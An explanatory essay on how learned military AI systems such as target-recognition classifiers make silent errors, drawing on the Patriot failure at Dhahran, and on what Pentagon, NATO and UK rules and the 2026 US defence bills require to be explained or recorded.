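# Explaining the Outputs of Military AI and Judging Which Errors Are Acceptable

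## How a learned system's errors differ from software failures

Armed forces use artificial intelligence largely because drones, satellites and radars collect more images and signals than analysts can look at. Software now marks vehicles in video, sorts intelligence reports and ranks possible targets. When a person makes the final decision using these results, the software is called a *decision-support system*. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. According to an April 2026 paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), press reports had by early 2026 described the use of Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, within Maven during operations against Iran.

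All these systems are sometimes wrong, and someone then has to decide whether the error is one the force accepted when it fielded the system or a sign of a defect that will cause the same error again. Engineers have long experience of making that judgement about ordinary software, but much of it does not carry over to systems that learn from data.

### Written rules and fitted models

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote and can inspect. In a program that accepts map coordinates for a fire mission, for example, a programmer writes a line to check that the latitude is between −90 and 90 degrees. If a clerk enters 134.5, the program stops and displays an error message. The check catches only the errors its author anticipated, so it accepts 34.5 typed in place of 35.4.

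A *learned system* gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data. To build an image classifier, developers collect pictures that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "artillery". The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a procedure runs a picture through the formula, measures how far the result is from the correct label, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The resulting classifier may be very good at telling tanks from trucks, though nobody has written a rule for what a tank looks like.

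A typical image classifier also has no rule for rejecting an image, so it must assign every image to one of the classes it was built with. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes. A model trained on cats and dogs, for example, works as if no other classes existed. If the three-class military model is given a photograph of a combine harvester, it will output "tank", "truck" or "artillery" in the usual format, with the usual confidence score. This is a *silent error*, a wrong output that looks like any other output and gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

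The harvester labelled "tank" is a *false positive*, a report of something that is not there. A tank under netting that the system misses is a *false negative*. Operators can reduce one kind of error, but increase the other, by moving the confidence threshold above which the system raises an alarm. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare tanks are in the area. False negatives are harder to notice because there is no alarm for anyone to check.

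### How an unfamiliar object gets a high confidence score

Most classifiers produce their confidence scores with a formula called *softmax*. The model first computes a raw score for each class, and softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in class *i* = exp(score *i*) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all classes)

Suppose the harvester, with its metal body and long protruding pipe, gets raw scores of 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for artillery.

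| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 148.4 | 0.936 |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 0.047 |
| Artillery | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| Sum | | 158.5 | 1.000 |

An operator sees "tank, 94%" when the raw scores for three classes are 5, 2 and 1. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −5, −8 and −9. If a high raw score means a good match, the picture now matches all three classes far worse, but the confidences stay the same. Softmax divides each score's exponential by the sum of all three, and the subtraction shrinks every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The confidences therefore depend only on the differences between scores, so they compare the available labels with each other and don't show whether any of them fits.

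Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested how much this matters for objects that resemble the known ones. They trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and then showed it 50 other types. A common safeguard accepts a label only if its softmax confidence clears a threshold. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that scored 0.9 or higher, this safeguard accepted 87% as known types. Replacing an older image encoder (the part of the network that turns a picture into numerical features) with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft correctly labelled and accepted from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft accepted from 48% to 87%. The training had rewarded only telling known types apart, which is a different skill from noticing that an aircraft is unfamiliar.

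Language models fail in a related way. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, point to the plausible but false statements these models make without warning. A language model can at least write "I don't know", but it isn't guaranteed to do so when it should.

### Calibration

An output of "tank, 94%" can be read as a 94% chance that the object is a tank only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. If about 900 of a thousand outputs with scores near 0.9 are correct, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 700 are, it is overconfident. As Valdenegro-Toro stresses, one can measure calibration only over a large set of cases, so good calibration does not establish whether any single output is correct. A model can also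 be perfectly calibrated while its scores are useless for sorting good answers from bad, as when it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8.

Ordinary training tends to produce overconfidence, because the labels are all-or-nothing and training keeps pushing the confidence in the winning label towards 1. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 2, the harvester's scores become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A real tank with the same raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 also drops to 0.74, so the method corrects the average confidence without helping to distinguish the harvester from real tanks.

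Calibration also holds only for the kind of data on which it was measured. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who degraded test images in increasingly severe steps. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the images got worse, across several datasets and several methods of estimating uncertainty. So the confidence score meant to alert an operator to possible errors becomes less reliable as conditions move away from the tested ones.

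### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. The inputs may look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The mix of objects may change, as when a model trained mostly on tanks encounters a supply column. The meaning of a label may also change, for instance when a force widens "military vehicle" to include armed pickups.

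Radar images of vehicles show how large the effect can be and how well a good test score can hide it. For more than 25 years, researchers have used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of terrain. A network trained and tested on those borders alone still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The terrain in the training and test images was so similar that the network could use it to identify the vehicle.

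Shaya then tested a newer, larger set of 40 civilian vehicle types. On fresh images from the two simple landscapes used in training, the network was right 96.8% of the time. On factory, urban and woodland scenes that were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 22.8%. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised it to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points, and the experiment does not identify what caused the rest of the drop. In a separate test of viewing angle, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

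A change smaller than a new landscape can also reduce a learned system's accuracy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch defence institute TNO tested one general-purpose image model on military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model was right on 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The researchers attributed the variation to video quality. There were only 289 images in total, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 45% and 88% is still too wide to dismiss. A single average over the three videos would have hidden it.

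### No single line to correct

Maven went through such a shift. ARI recounts that its image-recognition component had been trained on Middle Eastern data, mostly from the American years in Afghanistan, and was of little use when US staff tried to track refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI comments that this failure differed from a software bug because the algorithm was working as designed, but on inputs it was not designed for.

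That is right as far as it goes. A bug is a departure from what the program was supposed to do, and an engineer can find it by comparing the code with the specification. For "tell tanks from trucks" there is no specification at the level of the parameters. Browne and Bailey write that tracing how an input leads to an output in a large network "can be functionally impossible". Taken literally this is too strong, since an engineer who has the image and the model can replay every multiplication and arrive at the same wrong answer. The trouble is that the replay consists of millions of small operations, each carried out correctly. None of them is the mistake, and none has a stated purpose against which to check it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, most of them from the Pentagon's own AI office, accordingly list the difficulty of diagnosing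 failures among the costs of opacity. (Methods exist for estimating which parts of an image mattered to an output; how far they can be trusted is a dispute of its own.)

Developers cannot correct the error by editing one number. Each parameter affects the output for many images, so a change that stops the network from labeling the harvester a tank may also make it miss some real tanks. Developers instead add examples and train again, which shifts many parameters at once and can disturb answers that used to be right. Adding only some of the missing images can even lower accuracy, as one of Shaya's results shows. When the training set had no images from the test angle for any vehicle, accuracy on a given group of vehicles was 22.4%. When images from that angle were included for most other vehicles but not for that group, accuracy on the group fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of the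 group's images to the better-covered vehicles. Developers therefore have to test the old cases as well as the new ones after any retraining.

The same difficulty makes errors hard to prevent. Safety engineers traditionally list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out the consequences. Alblas and colleagues note that this suits rule-based systems, whose behaviour is explicit, but that testing every possible input to an image model is infeasible. Even for greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 39,000 digits. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs and infer how the model will behave on the rest.

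### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Conventional software can also fail without an obvious sign. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery stationed there to stop such missiles never engaged it. Programmers had written every rule in the Patriot's control software, and the software's output had been growing steadily less accurate for four days.

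*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, reconstructs a failure of the Patriot missile system. After the radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where it should appear next and examined only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction needed the object's speed and the time. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, but the computer had only 24 bits to store it. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) calculates that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the computed time lagged by 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds.

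| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. The same report gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last distance closer to 575 metres. At either speed, the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the right place.

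Skeel noticed that this could not fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, the interval between them is also too small by one part in a million, which is negligible. But programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, and had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The software was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

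Users had no sign of this error, because the computer went on calculating range gates as normal but put them in the wrong place. It differed from the harvester's error in what could be done once somebody suspected a fault. Israeli crews had recorded data from their own batteries, and on 11 February these showed the gate 20% off centre after eight hours. Because the error grew in proportion to running time, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would then lose its target. The defect was in a specific part of the code, and the size of the error could be calculated with a formula. The known remedy was to switch the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. GAO's investigators later confirmed the Army's diagnosis from the individual machine instructions and checked the correction by redoing the calculation.

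An exact diagnosis did not save anyone at Dhahran. Army officials did not calculate how much the clock error would grow over time. They assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for it to matter, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The diagnosis also depended on records that might not have existed, since the Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders had left external ones unused for fear that they would cause a shutdown. The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might have failed too, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

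Learned systems differ from conventional software more clearly in what engineers can learn from a failure once they notice it than in whether the failure is silent. Once engineers found the Patriot's fault, they could identify exactly the circumstances in which it would recur, but they cannot do the same when a learned system misreads a harvester.

### Systems that can decline to answer

A learned system does not have to answer every time. Developers can add a check on the input, or let the system abstain and pass the case to a person.

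Refusing to classify an input whenever softmax confidence is low can fail badly, for the reasons already given. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes a laboratory example from outside the military field, an electronic nose that recognises plant-root diseases by smell. The researchers withheld one disease at a time from training and tested whether the network's confidence could distinguish it from the diseases the network had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, softmax confidence scored 0.567, and temperature scaling did not fix the problem. An older method designed for this task, which measures how far the network's internal scores lie from those typical of each class, scored 0.928.

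Another check, the "energy" score, uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. It takes the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which is 5.07 for the harvester's first set of scores and −4.93 for the set with 10 subtracted. The lower value indicates that the second picture fits none of the classes well. In practice, the check does not always help. It did no better than softmax in the electronic nose, and in the aircraft experiment it failed to flag 98% of the high-scoring unfamiliar inputs.

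Chen, Xiao and Fang got better results by checking whether the new image resembles the training examples of the proposed class. Their check accepted only 7% of the high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft, but it also rejected 70% of the aircraft that the system did know. On a broader collection of everyday images, it accepted 34% of the high-scoring unfamiliar objects and rejected 24% of the known ones. A unit that installed such a check would have fewer silent errors but more manual work, and at the rates for aircraft, the classifier might save too little work to be worth buying.

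Some systems return a set of possible labels instead of one, and a long or empty set signals doubt. These systems can still miss an unfamiliar input. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) warns that a non-medical picture can come back with the single confident label "tuberculosis". Other tools monitor inputs for signs that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines three freely available ones with a search-and-rescue drone in mind. It measures each one's accuracy and decision time, because a warning is of little use after the drone has passed.

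Valdenegro-Toro concludes that detecting unfamiliar inputs remains unsolved and that a general solution is far off. In his deliberately easy demonstration, a network trained on handwritten digits was shown pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty separated the two groups well, scoring 0.97 on the same scale, but was almost zero for a few items of clothing. Input checks are worth having, and they make the contrast with the coordinate program less stark, but they can also fail without warning.

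### Residual error or recurring fault

Every fielded learned system still makes some errors, and Kapusta and colleagues base their framework on the premise that no system is free of risk. The authority that approves a system accepts a certain error rate for a stated use. When the system later produces a wrong output, it is natural to say that a few such errors were expected.

Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes uncertainty in the data, such as noisy sensors or mislabelled examples, from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. A picture too blurred for anyone to identify will produce some wrong answers whatever the developers do to the model. A type of vehicle or landscape missing from the training data will produce wrong answers every time it comes up, but better data would reduce these errors. Both kinds of error look the same on the operator's screen, where each might appear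 as "tank, 94%".

Errors from gaps in training data also tend to cluster. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier images of kinds of plankton and debris it had never seen. In their main dataset, the classifier labelled 28% of these images with a confidence above 0.90. It consistently mistook particular unknown kinds for particular known ones, enough to create the false appearance of a species bloom. A military analogue would be a classifier that labels one model of farm machine a "launcher" in every village where farmers own one.

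A total error count can hide such a cluster. Suppose an authority has accepted an error rate of 5%, and a review of 200 outputs finds 10 wrong, which is exactly the accepted rate. If 20 of the 200 images showed snow, and 8 of the 10 errors were among them, the system is wrong 40% of the time in snow and about 1% of the time elsewhere. A reviewer who sees one of those eight errors alone and knows only the overall rate will record it as expected, and the unit will keep using the system through the winter.

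To trace the error to the snow, the reviewer needs the original image and the model's exact version and settings, and must know whether the model was tested in those conditions and how often it erred. Seeing how the system handles similar images also helps. Alblas and colleagues are trying to automate part of this search by having a second AI model group a classifier's test images and describe what the images in each group have in common. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and they conclude that the method may eventually speed up human review but cannot yet replace it.

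With the Patriot, a single multiplication was enough to predict when the fault would return. With a learned system, people have to infer whether an error will recur, often with little time and only part of the record. They must judge whether a wrong output is one of the residual errors that someone knowingly accepted or comes from a group of inputs on which the system will keep failing. What would a commander, an investigator or an engineer need to know to tell the difference?

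## What military rules require to be explained

Armed forces' rules for AI only partly answer that question, and they tend to conflate two demands, explanation and traceability. An *explanation* is an account of why a system gave a particular output, addressed to a particular person for a particular purpose. *Traceability* is the ability to follow an output back through the data, model version, settings and human actions behind it. The harvester's "tank, 94%" can be fully traceable even if the engineer has no explanation to give a commander.

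### Rules already in force

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. Almost all of this concerns the system in general, including how developers built it, what data they used, and how units use it. An analyst could know all of that without knowing why a particular image triggered an alarm. The principles are internal policy, not law, and they do not define which personnel are relevant or how much understanding is appropriate.

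Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is more concrete. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It binds the whole department and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

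Other clauses of the directive come closer to requiring explanation. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the system's status. Training and doctrine must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The wording "explainable by" puts the burden of explaining the technology on people. An officer who can describe how the detector works in general would arguably meet this requirement without being able to explain any particular output.

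Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Each approval includes a *weapons review*, which checks whether forces can use the weapon lawfully. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval for urgent military need, but not the weapons review.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not cover a decision-support system that drafts a target list for a human planner. People also disagree about which weapons the directive covers. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

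NATO governments adopted six principles of responsible use in their AI strategy of October 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks at NATO or national level. The principle is a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation, and it does not specify who must understand an application or when. Its effect depends largely on how each member turns it into national rules.

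Britain has done so in the most detail. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. It covers decision-support tools and object detection in surveillance as well as weapons. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. Even the compulsory requirements allow some latitude. The ministry's cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and the ministry expects teams that cannot yet comply to assess the risk and plan a route to compliance.

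The British principle of understanding requires AI systems "and their outputs" to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", by means built into the design. In the same document, the ministry accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how a system reached an individual decision, and it gives priority to effectiveness and performance, which teams establish by testing. The two passages are compatible only if "understanding" an output can mean knowing how often outputs of that kind are right, which is a weaker requirement than knowing why the system produced that particular output.

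Project teams *must* identify every group that deals with the system and work out what level of understanding each needs. The provisions on the model itself are recommendations. Models *should* be transparent, explain their output appropriately and provide measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand. A British team could therefore field a detector that does not explain its output, provided it had analysed who needed to understand what and met those needs in some other way.

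The table sets out what these texts give each person.

| Person | When | What the rules in force provide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design and training | Auditable methods and data sources (2020 principles); a record of where data came from and of the model's known errors (JSP 936) |
| Tester | Before fielding and after changes | Evidence that the system works as expected in realistic conditions (Directive 3000.09); tests inside, at the edge of and beyond the intended conditions (JSP 936) |
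| Legal reviewer | Before development and before fielding | An account of the weapon and its intended use (Directive 3000.09); a role from the start of the project (JSP 936) |
| Operator | Before and during use | An understandable interface, system status and training in the system's limits (Directive 3000.09); a definition of the intended operating conditions (JSP 936) |
| Commander | Before use | An understanding of capabilities and limits (Directive 3000.09); for whoever owns the risk of reusing a model, its assumptions and known weaknesses (JSP 936) |
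| Investigator | After an error | Auditable documentation (2020 principles); controlled records of data and versions (JSP 936) |

Legal reviewers do their main work before the system has produced any output in the field, so they judge the weapon and its planned use. Investigators have the hardest question, whether an error will recur, and get the least specific help. The British list of groups who may need to understand a system, which is expressly incomplete, includes regulators, civilians and allied forces but not investigators. JSP 936 requires a unit to take a system out of use when it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. That reviewer will need to know whether the behaviour was outside the bounds, which is hard to see when an acceptable average hides eight snow errors.

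### The American bills of 2026

In June 2026 several members of Congress tried to turn parts of this policy into statute. The clearest requirements for explanation are in S.4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. The bill would require that operators receive "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" to understand, oversee and control the system. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for an investigator to check compliance after an engagement.

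Both clauses are weaker because they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and because the bill does not define decision logic. In conventional software, the decision logic could be the rule that produced the output. For a neural network, a contractor might hand over the stored model and the input image and claim to have supplied the decision logic, although an investigator could use them only to reproduce the output. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that understanding how AI reaches a planning decision is almost impossible. If the Pentagon took that view, it could treat very little of the requirement as practicable.

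Kelly's bill is stronger on patterns of error. It would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. A unit that sees a harvester labelled as a tank has only a single case, but an analyst who can search reports from twenty units may find that the detector makes this error every harvest. Analysts could find such a pattern without any explanation of how the model works, but only if people noticed and reported the errors.

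Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a broader framework in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill repeats the 2020 phrase about an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but drops the words about transparent and auditable methods and data sources. It keeps the requirements for understandable interfaces and for training in a system's limits, but does not use the word "explainable".

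The bill also sorts systems into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Other AI is at Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. The bill presents these levels as definitions of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a definition. But they classify the risk without specifying what a person must know or do at either level. The senior reviews apply to both levels, and the only duty expressly tied to Level 2 is a privacy assessment for AI.

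Coons and Reed (2026) write in their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that the bill requires human oversight, including a manual override, until AI achieves "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The bill contains no such threshold. The nearest clause exempts a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds, after review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them can block the exemption within 30 days.

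This standard compares systems for one use, but sets no error rate, confidence level or test method. An exempted weapon would not be subject to the bill's general policy, and the testing section covers only systems that are. A weapon that performed well enough could therefore be freed from the statutory requirement for an understandable interface as well as the requirement for supervision. The main dispute about unexplained outputs is whether good performance can replace understanding, and the senators' exemption would settle it in favour of performance.

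It is unclear whether the Coons-Reed bill's review clauses apply to decision-support systems. The clauses cover any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems to include software that ranks targets. But the bill exempts unarmed platforms, as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this second exemption could reasonably be read to cover the same software.

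The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of this framework in its draft of the annual defence act, which it approved by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows Coons and Reed but adds substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including an incident repository. The draft would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic and to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. It would also write the existing review under Directive 3000.09 into law.

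The House committee tried to close the gap around decision support. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1513 of its bill would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The subcommittee responsible named operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. Clark called this wider coverage a "big change". It would include the kind of software that he says the Pentagon used to plan strikes in Iran. However, the Pentagon would write the rules and decide how much explanation they require.

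### Pressure to field faster

The administration that would have to carry out these provisions has been ordering faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board with authority to waive requirements not imposed by statute, which include the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09. In June President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Writing the existing requirements into statute may therefore be useful mainly because the board could no longer waive them, and less because of any new wording.

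The Coons-Reed bill would also promote military AI, making it policy to "maximize uses" of it as far as practicable. Each approval under the bill would last three years and extend to substantially similar variants. Whether a retrained model counts as a similar variant matters a good deal, because retraining can make a model wrong on questions it used to answer correctly. Another clause would require appropriate testing of changes after the first operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing chief, would oversee that testing. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds.

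None of these provisions had become law by 8 December 2026. That day the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence act, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released separate versions that still differed. In the House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading under procurement or research refers to explaining outputs or recording targeting logic. The closest is section 217, on a "test and evaluation repository", whose heading does not mention incidents. This is weak evidence about the whole act, because the House committee had placed its own provision much later in the bill, in section 1513.

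### Turning "explainable" into something a tester can check

The American, NATO and British texts all use the word "appropriate", which leaves the standard to be set later by whoever runs the project. That is defensible, since a pilot and an accident investigator need different explanations. But a contract clause stating that "the detector's outputs shall be explainable" sets no standard that a detector could fail. Someone has to write down who needs the explanation, what question it must answer, how long that person has, and what result counts as success.

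JSP 936 sets out most of the method across several sections. Teams must analyse what each group needs to understand and turn users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria. Each requirement should have a way to demonstrate it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance. The following example shows how a team might apply this method to a detector that marks military vehicles in drone images. The figures are illustrative, and a real team would take them from the mission.

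| Audience | Question | Time limit | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image analyst who receives an alert | Should I pass this on as a military vehicle? | 60 seconds | Analysts reject at least 170 of 200 wrong alerts and accept at least 188 of 200 correct ones |
| Commander planning a mission | In which of the expected conditions is the detector too unreliable to use? | 10 minutes | Commanders name the right conditions in 18 of 20 planning exercises |
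| Investigator after a wrong output | What did the system receive and do, and how did it perform on similar images? | One working day | An investigator from outside the project reproduces 50 of 50 randomly chosen outputs, and for each finds the relevant test results or establishes that there are none |

For the analyst's test, the testers collect 400 alerts, half of them wrong, and know the true answer for each. They should draw many of the wrong alerts from objects and landscapes missing from the training data, since those produce the errors that recur. For each alert, the analyst sees the image, the label, the confidence score and the explanation. The explanation might mark the part of the image that most affected the score, show the most similar training pictures, and report how the detector performed in tests on that kind of terrain.

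When the detector labels the harvester "tank, 94%", the display marks the long unloading pipe. It also shows three training pictures of tanks in a desert and a note that the developers did not train the detector on farm machinery or test it on farmland. The analyst has good reason to reject the alert. If the display had only marked the pipe, the analyst might have taken it for a gun barrel and passed the alert on with more confidence than before. Either display would have met a requirement for just "a visual explanation".

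The pass marks are set high enough that analysts are unlikely to reach them by luck. Suppose the force wants analysts to catch more than 80% of wrong alerts. Analysts whose true rate was slightly below 80% would often reach 160 out of 200 by luck. Even with a true rate of 80%, they would score 170 or more only about 4% of the time, so 170 is reasonable evidence that they do better. If the force also wants analysts to accept more than 90% of correct alerts, the same reasoning gives a pass mark of 188 out of 200, which analysts with a true rate of 90% would reach about 3% of the time. The calculation assumes that the 400 judgements are independent. With only two or three analysts, one person's habits could decide the result, so the testers need a larger group.

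Both counts are necessary because an analyst who rejects every alert scores 200 out of 200 on the wrong alerts but makes the detector worthless. The time limit also matters. A display that takes analysts ten minutes to interpret correctly may suit intelligence work but be useless to a crew tracking a moving vehicle.

The testers also need a second group of analysts who see the same images, labels and scores without the explanation. If this group rejects 172 of the wrong alerts, the explanation has added nothing. If it rejects 120, the explanation has probably helped. The trial measures only the analysts' decisions, so a different kind of test is needed to establish whether the marked pipe drove the score.

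The investigator needs usable records. If 6% of outputs had missing or unusable records, a random draw of 50 would contain none of them only about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). If all 50 have usable records, a failure rate of 6% or more is therefore unlikely. The same check would have revealed the lack of recordings from the American Patriot batteries.

A detector may fail the analyst's requirement and still be right far more often than a person looking at the same images. The approving authority could then restrict it to the terrain where analysts passed, require confirmation from a second sensor, or field it on its test record alone. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that individual decisions may be impossible to explain, which keeps the last option open. Kelly's bill would make that option harder to justify in the United States, because the Pentagon would first have to show that giving operators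 more of the system's decision logic was impracticable.

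## The case against acting on unexplained outputs

Some lawyers and humanitarian organisations oppose fielding a detector on its test record alone, at least where its output could lead to an attack. They argue that people cannot properly make the judgements that the law of armed conflict requires before using force if nobody can find out why the system labelled something a target.

### The legal duties

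Most of the duties they rely on are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

| Duty | Article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 | Forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives |
| Military objectives | 52(2) | An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" |
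| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | If in doubt, forces must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Forces must aim each attack at a specific military objective, with weapons that they can direct at it and whose effects they can limit |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Forces must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage |
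| Precautions | 57 | Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military |
| Weapons review | 36 | A state developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the main rules on attacks as also being customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. For cases of doubt, the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a judgement about whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", and attributes the firmer presumption of civilian status to the Protocol.

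A commander who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a harvester, is being put to military use must presume that it is not. If the system mislabels the harvester as "tank, 94%" and gives no sign of the error, the commander sees a military objective and has no reason for doubt, so the presumption may never apply. Seeing what the label was based on might give the commander a reason to question it.

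### Right answers for wrong reasons

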